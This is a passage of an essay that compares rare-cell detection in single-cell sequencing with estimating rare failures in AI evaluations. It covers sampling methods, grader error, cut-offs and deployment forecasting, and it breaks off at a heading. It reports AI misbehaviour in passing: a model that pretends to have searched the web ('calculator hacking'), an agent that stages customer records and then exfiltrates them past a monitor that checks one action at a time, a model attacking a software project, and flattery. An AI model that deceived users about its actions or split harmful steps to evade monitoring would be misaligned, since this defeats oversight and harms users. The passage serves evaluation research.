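Newer agents are also inconsistent. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 50 long professional tasks, with each run graded as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The grade changed between runs on anywhere from 18% of tasks (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 46% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Of 180 cases in which an agent passed a task on its first run on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal, the agent failed at least one of the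 other four runs in 68. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 21 of 43 tasks.

Most of the variation came from a minority of tasks. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on a larger set of 87 tasks, its score on the typical task hardly changed. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The grade changed on 25% of the 87 tasks, compared with 46% in the separate test of 50 tasks from the same set. Five runs therefore give only a rough measure of instability.

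Agents can also fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one category, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and their failures recurred. In another category, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it solved at least once.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years on two benchmarks, running each task five times. They gave each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Consistency was low or modest for every model, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy.

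A task that fails once in a thousand runs still gets a consistency score of 0.996, so a high score does not rule out a rare failure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Finding a failure that occurs once in a million runs by direct sampling is usually too expensive. Yet a service with a million requests a day would have at least one such failure on 63% of days. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate these rates from much smaller samples.

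Wu and Hilton studied the problem in three small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text and chose target tokens (words or parts of words) that a model predicted next for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true rates on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no inputs that produced the target token.

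The most accurate methods used importance sampling, a form of enrichment with known weights. They oversampled inputs that made the model more likely to produce the target token, then weighted each input by its natural probability divided by its probability of selection.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can produce an estimate even when the sample contains no rare cases. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so n inputs give n² combinations. It was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so recombining them can bias the estimate.

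Wu and Hilton's setting was far from real use, since the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the output was a single token. Jones and colleagues studied requests for dangerous information, and tried to forecast the worst result among tens of thousands of requests from a test of 1,000 or fewer. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability that the model's output shows the harmful behaviour. A request that the model nearly always refuses still has some small probability.
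2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability P to a score, −log(−log P), and fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The forecast shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If the fitted line gives a worst probability of 10^−6 for 100 requests and 10^−4 for 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third each time, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

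Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. In most tests, the harmful behaviour was producing one fixed sentence of instructions, because software can calculate the probability of a given sentence without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test requests.

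The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests and that the straight line continues beyond the data. The first assumption would fail if users changed their approach after seeing the model's answers. The line is based on ten requests, and Jones and colleagues checked the extrapolation only up to about a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. A service with billions of requests would need a longer extrapolation.

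The fixed sentence is also a poor proxy for all the ways a model could give harmful help. Estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires many samples per request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.

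To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model.

For example, suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers is harmful, and half of the unsafe version's are. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, each gets a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version contains about 250 harmful ones, so the estimated rate for the original model is (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

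The unsafe model must produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If it rarely gives an answer that accounts for much of the original's risk, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing the two models and by switching back to the original partway through an answer. With 10–20 times fewer samples, their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to check probabilities far below one in 10,000.

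Angell and colleagues had another model make small changes to the wording of 309 of the requests, producing 25 versions of each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe. However, using estimates for 30% of the reworded requests, Angell and colleagues could reliably forecast the worst risk among the remaining 70%. Both sets came from the same source, as Jones and colleagues' method also requires.

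Making an unsafe version requires access to the model's internals, and the tests covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length first. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need an unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and regularly shifts effort toward partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure. If the software continues one of these beginnings ten times instead of once, each continuation counts a tenth as much, so the estimate still reflects the natural rate. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large models. The method still uses the model's internal activity to choose which beginnings to favor, so an outsider who sees only the finished answers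 could not apply it in this form.

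## How can a real rare group be told from an artefact?

A larger sample contains more members of a rare group, but also more measurement errors. Errors with a common cause resemble one another, so software can cluster them as it clusters cells of one type. A fault in 0.4% of the droplets could produce a cluster about as large as the one that revealed the pulmonary ionocytes.

### Two cells in one droplet

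When two cells enter the same droplet, they share a barcode, so software records them as one cell. *Doublet identification in single-cell sequencing data using scDblFinder* (Germain, Lun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of these doublets rises with the number of cells captured, and that 10–20% is now common. A doublet of two similar cells looks like an ordinary cell and does little harm, but one that combines two different types expresses the markers of both and can look like a new type.

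Suppose an experiment yields 10,000 barcodes, of which 10% are doublets, and two cell types make up 30% and 5% of the cells. A random pair of cells contains one of each type with probability 2 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 3%, so about 30 of the 1,000 doublets combine these two types. Those doublets make up 0.3% of the data, a share that a real rare type could also have.

One remedy is to mix cells from several donors before loading them. A droplet that contains the genetic variants of two people must be a doublet. This method misses doublets formed by two cells from the same donor, which are a tenth of all doublets when ten donors contribute equally.

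Software can look for the rest by adding up the profiles of random pairs of real cells to make artificial doublets, then flagging barcodes that resemble them. In one complex sample, Germain and colleagues estimated that their program, scDblFinder, found 87% of the doublets that combined different types, and that 17% of its flags were wrong. A real cell partway between two types also resembles an artificial doublet, so deleting every flagged barcode can delete a real group.

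### Stray RNA

Some cells burst during preparation and release their RNA into the liquid, and every droplet takes in a little of it. Cargnelli, Nielsen and Madsen (2026), in *Benchmarking computational decontamination of ambient RNA*, measured this stray RNA in samples that mixed species or mouse strains. Any mouse RNA in a human cell, for example, must be stray. On average, stray RNA made up 7.8% of the molecules in samples of whole cells and 11.8% in samples of nuclei.

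In studies of the human brain, stray RNA from neurons has both created a false cell group and hidden a real one. Several studies had labelled a group of cells as immature oligodendrocytes, a young form of the cells that insulate nerve fibres. *Neuronal ambient RNA contamination causes misinterpreted and masked cell types* (2022) showed that these were nuclei of ordinary support cells contaminated with the neurons' RNA. Removing the contamination revealed a rare type of oligodendrocyte precursor that most earlier studies of adult human brains had missed.

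Droplets without a cell contain only stray RNA, so analysts can use them to measure its profile and subtract it from the cells' data. Cargnelli and colleagues compared seven programs that remove stray RNA and found that CellBender, DecontX and SoupX generally did well. But every program also removed some of the cells' own RNA, and about as much from clean samples as from contaminated ones. scAR removed the most stray RNA but also 44.5% of the genuine signal, especially from weakly expressed genes.

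*The effect of background noise and its removal* found that stray RNA made marker genes harder to detect but had little effect on clustering. Correcting for it is therefore worthwhile only when a sample is clearly contaminated.

### Undetected transcripts

Zeros can make up to 90% of a single-cell table, compared with 10–40% of a bulk table, according to Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Statistics or biology*. They note that true zeros and missed transcripts are hard to tell apart without other evidence.

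Missed transcripts can make one cell type look like two. Suppose a laboratory processes identical cells in two batches and captures 12.8% of the RNA molecules in the first but 7.1% in the second. A gene with ten RNA copies per cell is then detected in 75% of the cells in the first batch and 52% in the second. If thousands of genes show similar gaps, software may report two clusters. The best protection is to divide the cells from every donor and condition among the batches, then check whether a new cluster comes mostly from one batch or has unusually few detected genes.

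Imputation, which fills in the zeros with estimates, is a riskier remedy. Imputation programs usually estimate a missing value from similar cells in the same table, which can exaggerate patterns that arose by chance. In *False signals induced by single-cell imputation*, Andrews and Hemberg (2019) shuffled the values of genes that showed no clear difference between two cell types, so any later difference had to be false. They then applied six imputation methods. Several produced many false differences, and all six made the marker genes of cell types less reproducible between two sequencing technologies. Of the six, SAVER was the least likely to create false results.

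### Stress from separating the tissue

Laboratories often use warm enzymes to separate a tissue into loose cells, which can change the cells' gene expression before anyone measures it. In *Single-cell sequencing reveals dissociation-induced gene expression in tissue subpopulations*, van den Brink, Sage and colleagues (2017) found a distinct subpopulation of muscle stem cells. The cells were real, but a standard separation procedure had caused their distinctive expression. The researchers found similar subpopulations in other datasets and warned that several published studies might need reinterpretation.

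Separating cells at low temperature reduces the problem. *Systematic assessment of tissue dissociation and storage biases* compared about 23,000 mouse kidney cells separated by a cold or a warm method. In at least one cell type, 64 genes were more active after warm separation than after cold. They included *Fos* and *Jun*, which cells switch on soon after a disturbance. Some cell types reacted more than others, so the procedure can also create false differences between types.

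In brain tissue, enzymes mainly affect microglia, the brain's immune cells. *Dissection of artifactual and confounding glial signatures by single-cell sequencing* describes a procedure that prevents this reaction. It also reports a similar pattern in nuclei from human brains after death, so sequencing nuclei does not completely solve the problem.

Analysts can also use software to remove stressed cells from the data, as *From stressed satellite cells to mouse and human gastruloids* (van den Brink, 2020) describes. But real injury can switch on the same genes as this stress, so in a study of damaged tissue the software could remove the cells of interest.

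### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Random variation can also produce convincing clusters, even without laboratory errors. After clustering, analysts usually test which genes differ between the clusters. If both steps use the same counts, the test is circular, because the clustering has already grouped the cells to make the clusters as different as possible. A long list of significant genes then doesn't show that the clusters are real.

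In *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) call this double dipping. They simulated 500 cells with five genes and drew every count from the same distribution, with a mean of 5, so there were no groups to find. They then used software to divide the cells into two clusters and tested each gene for a difference between the clusters. All five appeared to differ significantly.

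If an analyst sorts 500 such cells by their count of one gene and splits the list in half, the upper half averages about 6.75 copies and the lower half about 3.25. An ordinary test, which assumes that the analyst chose the halves without looking at the counts, would put the difference at about 28 standard errors.

Holding back some of the cells for the test doesn't help, because the analyst must assign those cells to clusters and can do so only by looking at their counts. Neufeld and colleagues instead split the counts:

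1. For each molecule in the table, software in effect tosses a coin and puts the molecule in either a training table or a test table. A count of 7 might become 4 and 3.
2. The analyst clusters the cells using only the training table.
3. The analyst keeps those cluster labels and tests the genes using only the test table.

If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the simplest model of random counts, the two parts of each count are independent. A count that is high by chance in the training table is then no more likely to be high in the test table. But each table has only half the molecules, so the clusters are less accurate and the variance of an estimated difference doubles. This is a particular problem for rare groups and weakly expressed genes.

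Real counts often vary more than the Poisson model allows. A common alternative gives a gene with mean μ a variance of μ + μ²/b, where a smaller b means more variation. The two halves of a split count are then correlated. The correlation is 0.33 when b equals the mean. When b is a tenth of the mean, the correlation is 0.83 and the test is nearly as misleading as double dipping. In the developing heart cells that Neufeld and colleagues analysed, b was larger than the mean in most cases. *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023) adapts the method to counts with this extra variation.

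Count splitting protects only against false clusters that arise by chance. A doublet's molecules and the transcripts of stress genes end up in both tables, so a cluster of doublets or stressed cells can pass the test as easily as a real cell type.

### Why more cells cannot replace more donors

The unit of replication is whatever researchers must take new samples of for a result to generalise. To learn how a disease affects people, they need to sample more people, because another thousand cells from the same person add little.

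Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, showed that treating each cell as a replicate can produce false differences between groups. They took 14 datasets with at least six untreated samples each, randomly split those samples into mock "treatment" and "control" groups, and looked for genes that differed. Methods that compared individual cells found far too many, in some cases hundreds. In simulations, adding cells made the problem worse, while adding replicates reduced it.

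Suppose a gene's average varies between donors with a standard deviation of 1 copy, and its count varies among one donor's cells with a standard deviation of 3 copies. A study compares two groups of three donors and sequences 1,000 cells from each donor. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 0.82 copies, nearly all of it from variation between donors. An analyst who treats the 3,000 cells in each group as independent calculates a standard error of 0.08 copies, so an ordinary chance difference of 0.8 copies looks like ten standard errors. With 10,000 cells per donor, the same difference looks like more than 30 standard errors.

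The remedy is to combine the cells of one type from each donor into a single profile, called a pseudobulk, and compare the donors. Squair and colleagues tested 14 methods on 18 datasets with matching bulk data. The six methods that agreed best with the bulk results all used pseudobulks. When they combined random groups of cells instead of cells from the same donor, the advantage disappeared.

They also checked the methods in mice with spinal cord injuries by staining tissue for genes that only one method had identified. Staining confirmed five of six genes from the pseudobulk method but only three of 13 from the method that compared cells. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* found that ignoring donors produced many false positives too. Researchers have disagreed more over mixed models, which keep every cell but account for the variation between donors.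 Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, corrected an earlier comparison and found that pseudobulk methods did better.

The bulk average hid the ionocytes because it mixed different cell types. Averaging cells of one type within one donor avoids that problem and leaves one value for each independent donor.

The false discoveries in these studies were genes, but the number of donors also matters when judging a new group of cells. A cluster from one donor could reflect that person's genetics, illness or sample preparation. The ionocytes were more convincing because two teams found them independently, in both mice and human cells.

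### Faulty items and unfinished answers

Some artefacts in AI evaluations come from the test items. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark item where the correct answer was "$5" but the grading program rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". If a test contained many such items, a model would look weak on questions about money.

Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues at Stanford looked for faulty benchmark questions by finding those that unusually many models got wrong. A language model then assessed these questions and explained which ones a person should review. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. In one case, corrections moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

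The other 16% are a reason to have a person check each item before deleting it, because automatic deletion could hide a real weakness that most models share. The 84% figure also does not measure how many faulty items the search missed.

Other false failures occur when a model reaches its token limit before it finishes answering. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave Qwen and DeepSeek models 150 mathematics questions and 150 multiple-choice science questions, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. In mathematics, 49 of 450 Qwen outputs reached the limit before giving a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 from DeepSeek. None of the science answers did. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models finished all five of their cut-off mathematics answers and got three right.

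A program that clusters failures might group the unfinished answers as errors in long calculations, even though the limit was the immediate cause. Evaluators should therefore record how each run ended and whether it contained a readable answer before they grade it. They can then rerun unfinished answers with a higher limit. If real users face the same limit, these failures affect them too, but raising the limit may be enough to fix the problem.

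The grading program also made mistakes. It put DeepSeek 7.9 percentage points behind Qwen in mathematics at the lower limit. Yang and Hou then used three language models as judges to recheck some of the answers it had not accepted, and DeepSeek moved 6.9 points ahead. The judges rechecked 70 answers from DeepSeek but only 24 from Qwen, so the reversal does not establish which models were better. However, across the full study, all three judges accepted 118 of the 164 rechecked answers, so most of these apparent failures were probably correct.

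### Why a good grader can be mostly wrong about rare failures

Suppose an evaluator searches 100,000 runs for a failure that occurs in 0.1% of them. The grader flags 90% of the real failures (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the other runs unflagged (its specificity).

| | Real failures | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
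| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are real. The specificity would have to be about 99.91% for half the flags to be real.

The false flags may also form the clearest clusters. If 300 of them come from one formatting mistake, they outnumber all the real failures and closely resemble one another. An evaluator should read a sample from each cluster before interpreting it.

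The flags alone are also a poor guide to the failure rate. An evaluator who knows the grader's accuracy can correct for it:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the estimate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%. But if the evaluator assumes a specificity of 98.9% instead of 99%, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring specificity that precisely would take a very large set of correctly labelled runs.

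Checking the flagged runs again is more practical. A second grader with the same accuracy and independent errors would keep 81 of the 90 real failures and about 10 of the 999 false flags, so 89% of the remaining flags would be real. But the second check would not remove an error that both graders make, such as rejecting "$5.00". Yang and Hou warn that language models may agree on a wrong grade because they share training data. A person could review all 1,089 flagged runs, though this would not find the ten failures that the first grader missed.

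### Related items and repeated searches

Test items often come in families, such as 20 questions about one passage or 20 versions of one template. A model that misunderstands the passage may get most of the questions wrong, so the 20 results, like measurements of cells from one donor, are not independent.

With m items in each family and a correlation of r between results in the same family, the variance of the average is larger than for independent items by a factor of

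1 + (m − 1) × r.

Suppose a test has 50 passages with 20 questions each, a pass rate of 90% and a within-passage correlation of 0.3. The factor is 6.7, so the 1,000 questions are about as informative as 149 independent ones, and the standard error is 2.5 points instead of 0.95. As with donors, the remedy is to average the results within each family and calculate the standard error from those averages. Similarly, a cluster of 25 failed runs is weak evidence of a general failure mode if all 25 come from one passage.

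An evaluator who searches many slices and reports only the worst can make a uniform model look as if it has a specific weakness. Suppose a model fails 10% of every kind of request, and an evaluator examines 200 separate slices with 100 independent items each. Any one slice has about a 1% chance of containing 18 or more failures, so the evaluator can expect about two such slices and has an 87% chance of finding at least one.

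A standard correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of slices, which raises the requirement to 23 failures. This prevents most false findings but also misses real ones. A slice with a true failure rate of 20%, twice the average, reaches 23 failures only 26% of the time. The evaluator must also count every slice examined, which is difficult when software tries thousands of possible groupings or a person scans the results by eye.

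### Confirmation on fresh data

Biologists often confirm a sequencing result by staining intact tissue, as Squair and colleagues did. This shows which cells in a thin slice contain a chosen RNA or protein. It does not require separating the cells or loading them into droplets, so separation stress and doublets cannot explain the result. Staining tissue from new animals or donors also tests whether the finding applies beyond the original samples. In her thesis, van den Brink stresses that single-cell results need this kind of microscopy validation.

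An evaluator can check a suspected slice by testing it again with new items. In the search of 200 slices, the evaluator could keep every slice with at least 18 failures and test each on 100 new items. A slice selected by chance would average 10 failures in the second test and have a 1% chance of reaching 18 again. A slice with a true failure rate of 20% would pass both tests 53% of the time, about twice as often as it would pass the strict single test.

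If the failures disappear when the evaluator reruns the original items, they were probably due to chance. If they recur, the cause could be a faulty item, an output limit, a grading error or a real weakness. New items help to separate these causes if the evaluator describes the suspected failure in writing first and does not adjust the description to fit the new results. The new items should come from different templates or authors, and a person should check at least some of the grades.

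Matched pairs of questions can test the suspected cause. For the medical model that might fail when a child's weight is in pounds, an evaluator could write 100 new dosing questions and give each one in pounds and in kilograms. If the model fails 40 of the questions in pounds and 10 in kilograms, the unit is the likely cause, because the questions are otherwise the same. If it fails 10 of each, the unit is probably not the cause. The original failures may still be real, and the evaluator would have to look for something else those questions had in common.

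## Where does the comparison between cells and model outputs fail?

The biologists' methods carry over to AI evaluation only as far as runs behave like cells. The table of correspondences at the start made five assumptions:

1. The units are discrete, so different people count them in the same way.
2. The groups exist apart from the analyst who describes them.
3. The population has a make-up of its own, which a sample can estimate.
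4. Measuring the units does not change them.
5. Each group has its own carriers, so someone can remove or treat it without affecting the rest.

Cells do not meet all these conditions perfectly either, so what matters is how much worse model outputs do.

### Where does one run end?

A membrane separates each cell's RNA from its neighbours', so two laboratories that count the cells in a suspension should get about the same number. One exception is the skeletal muscle fibre, a single cell with so many nuclei that counting nuclei gives a much higher total than counting cells.

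Model output is a string of tokens with no such boundary, so evaluators can divide it into replies, conversations or whole tasks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their grading software labelled only the last reply in each sample, so their rates are per reply. In real use, for example, GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking" in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, meaning that it used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched the web.

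A failure rate of 0.0352% per reply is not enough to calculate a rate per conversation. Suppose every conversation has 20 replies. If failures occur independently, 1 − (1 − 0.000352)^20, or 0.70%, of conversations contain at least one. If every affected conversation has the failure in all 20 replies, the share is only 0.035%.

The choice of unit can also determine whether a grader detects a failure. An agent might copy customer records to a temporary folder, then an hour later send the folder's contents to an outside server as part of a routine test. A grader that evaluates one action at a time might approve both. OpenAI discusses this problem in a post on models that work for long periods. After several incidents, the company paused internal use of a new model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

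Evaluators can deal with this by choosing a unit that suits the purpose and stating it. A rate per conversation suits a person who chats with a model, and a rate per task suits a company that gives it whole jobs. Biologists make a similar choice when they decide whether to average over cells or donors. But published failure rates that use different units are not comparable.

### The dispute over cell types

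The boundaries between kinds of model failure are often unclear, whereas a neuron and a liver cell are plainly different. But biologists disagree about cell types too. In a 2022 review, the neuroscientist Hongkui Zeng writes that the field has no consistent, standard definition of a cell type. Researchers classify cells by shape, connections, electrical behaviour and gene expression, but these properties do not always produce the same groups, so it is often impossible to draw clear boundaries. Zeng also considers it an open question how far the clusters in single-cell data represent true types.

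According to *Representing and extracting knowledge from single-cell data*, definitions of cell types have largely followed the available instruments. Biologists first grouped cells by how they looked under a microscope, and later by the surface proteins that sorting machines could detect. Domcke (2023) adds that the names became muddled and eventually differed between subfields.

Some cell types in the airway are also disputed. Dudchenko, Ordovas-Montanes and Bingle (2023), in *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates*, describe an atlas of 58 cell types in the human lung, 14 of them listed as new. They argue that large-scale comparisons of many datasets will be needed to decide whether some of the populations described as novel are new, or are types at all. Cells of an established type can also change into another type. For example, club cells in a mouse's airway can turn back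 into basal cells after an injury.

Cell types and states are also hard to separate. *A who's who of cell types in skeletal muscle* lists 62 types and describes a grey zone in which cells resemble one another because they are going through the same process, such as dividing. Trapnell (2015), in *Defining cell types and states with single-cell genomics*, recalls the biologist C. H. Waddington's metaphor of cells travelling across a landscape of possible states. A cell type is a valley in this landscape where many cells settle, though some cells are always on the slopes.

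This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. Zeng's main principle is that cell types are products of evolution and that the genome encodes their identities. A small set of master genes switches on the characteristic genes of each type, and related species have matching types. Biologists can therefore test a proposed type with evidence that was not used in the clustering. Ionocytes passed such tests, because they depend on the master gene *Foxi1* and resemble cells in frogs and fish. Dudchenko and colleagues report that biologists now widely accept them as a type.

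Researchers know of no such code for a model's failure modes. The nearest equivalent is a failure that recurs in separately trained models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and the researchers found similar results in models from other developers. That suggests a common cause, perhaps in the training data or methods, but does not show how to distinguish this failure from others.

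Zeng and Sanes recommend a more useful test, which is to classify cells by several quantitative features and draw boundaries where the variation is discontinuous, meaning that few cells have intermediate values. Some AI failures would pass this test, since an agent either deleted a file or did not, and calculator hacking leaves a record of the browser call, but many others vary by degree.

### How a cut-off sets the failure rate

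Suppose a user discusses a business plan with a model, and the model praises the plan a little more in each of ten replies. A grader scores every reply for flattery from 0 to 100. Across many such conversations, the average score is 20 for the first reply and rises by 5 with each reply, reaching 65 in the tenth. Each conversation's scores differ from these averages by a fixed amount, and these amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

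To report a failure rate, the evaluator must choose a score above which a reply counts as a failure:

| Cut-off | Conversations with at least one failure | Replies that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 69% | 18% |
| 70 | 31% | 5.6% |
| 80 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 90 | 0.6% | 0.08% |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but failures appear in most conversations with a cut-off of 60 and are a rare group with a cut-off of 90.

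If the high-scoring conversations formed a separate group, the rate would instead stay flat over a range of cut-offs. Suppose that 5% of conversations score about 90 and the others about 20, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. Any cut-off from 40 to 75 then gives a rate of 5.0%. An evaluator can therefore look for a separate group by calculating the rate at many cut-offs.

Averages over many conversations cannot provide this check. *Defining cell types and states with single-cell genomics* illustrates the problem in a figure about bulk measurements over time. If the cells going through a process are not synchronized, each time point mixes cells at different stages, and the average may resemble none of them.

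Conversations can also change at different times. Suppose that at each reply from the second to the tenth, a twelfth of all conversations jump from a flattery score of 20 to 80. The average again starts at 20 and rises by 5 per reply to 65. The evaluator could examine what happened just before each jump, which isn't possible when flattery grows gradually. Only the scores of individual conversations distinguish the two cases.

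Developers already publish rates that depend on a cut-off. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs in the evaluated model's internal activity that it treats the situation as a test. According to cheema, Anthropic reports the share scoring 6 or more, which was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This cut-off has a clear meaning because a score of 6 or more requires a link between the internal signs and a concrete choice by the model. The two percentages do not show how many transcripts scored 5, or whether the gap between the models would be as large at another cut-off.

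### Do degrees of membership or continuous maps help?

An evaluator could replace the cut-off with a degree of membership in the flattery group for each reply. Suppose this rises linearly from 0 at a score of 60 to 1 at a score of 80. The average membership of the final replies in the example is then 33%. Small grading errors matter less, because moving a score from 69 to 71 changes membership by only 0.1. But the evaluator now has to choose two debatable numbers instead of one, and if the line runs from 70 to 90 instead, the average falls to 10%.

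A more thorough change is to do without groups. Aubin, Montelongo and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering-independent estimation of cell abundances in bulk tissues using single-cell RNA-seq data*, do this for deconvolution. Their method, ConDecon, has no signature matrix and no list of cell types:

1. The software compares the bulk profile with every cell in a single-cell reference. It measures how similarly the two rank the most variable genes, from least to most active.
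2. It makes many artificial bulk samples by drawing cells from the reference. Cells with similar expression have similar chances of selection, and the software records how much of each part of the reference went into each sample.
3. From these samples, it learns how a pattern of similarities relates to a pattern of cell abundances.
4. It applies the same relationship to the real bulk sample and gives every reference cell a likelihood of being present in the tissue.

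The result is a map of the reference cells with some regions weighted more heavily than others. Analysts can add up the weights in a region to get the share of a conventional cell type.

In simulated tissues with distinct cell types, ConDecon's estimates of each type's share had an average correlation of 0.75 with the true shares. Aubin and colleagues also simulated cells that develop gradually from one immature form into two or three mature ones, and there the estimates for individual cells had an average correlation of 0.40 with the true values. The second task is harder because it requires an estimate for each cell instead of a total for each type. The team also applied ConDecon to ependymomas, a type of childhood brain tumour, and found a consistent shift in the activity of the tumours' immune cells, which a list of fixed types could easily have missed.

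ConDecon still depends on its reference. When Aubin and colleagues analysed bone marrow with a reference that also included kidney cells, the software assigned an average of 24% of the total to kidney-only cell populations. They recommend a reference of at least 5,000 cells, with 100 of each type or state, which is hard to meet for rare groups. The method is probably also better at detecting broad shifts than tiny, isolated groups, because the artificial samples vary smoothly across similar cells.

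Evaluators could map transcripts in the same way, placing similar ones close together and colouring each by its flattery score. A gradual increase in flattery would appear as a gradual change in colour, and comparing maps of the old and new versions of a model could show where the new one had become more flattering. The map would describe a gradual failure better than any set of categories. It would be less reliable than a map of cells, because evaluators have no standard set of features for comparing transcripts.

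The map also does not show how often the model flatters people too much, which a customer may want to know. Measuring that requires a cut-off score, which should be based on the consequences of the flattery. For example, an evaluator might test at what score users begin to invest in bad plans.

### A mix of requests that keeps changing

A tissue sample has a definite mix of cells when a surgeon removes it, but a model's failure rate depends on what people ask. Suppose a model fails on half of the requests that use a certain trick to get around its rules, and on 0.1% of all others. If 0.1% of requests use the trick, the overall failure rate is 0.15%. If the trick spreads to 2% of requests, the overall rate rises to 1.1%, even though the model has not changed.

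Tissues also change, as the melanoma cultures did, but not because someone published a study of them. Attackers, however, can read about a model's weakness and exploit it.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the mix matters in ordinary use. In a method they call deployment simulation, they took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then graded the replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

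Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's release period than from one model to the next. A changing mix of requests may explain part of this, but OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so the researchers could not separate the two causes.

Still, recent requests were a fairly good guide to later ones. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but occurred in 35.2. This error came mainly from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Without such differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Older requests were less useful. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average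 factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

These results do not cover determined attackers, who can change their methods after a release. Williams and colleagues also warn that the forecasts may fail if a model gains major new abilities, because old conversations contain no requests that depend on those abilities. Their sample left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. An evaluator can partly allow for a changing mix by publishing a failure rate for each slice, so others can recalculate the overall rate. This helps only if each slice is narrow enough that its failure rate stays stable.

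### Models that recognise tests

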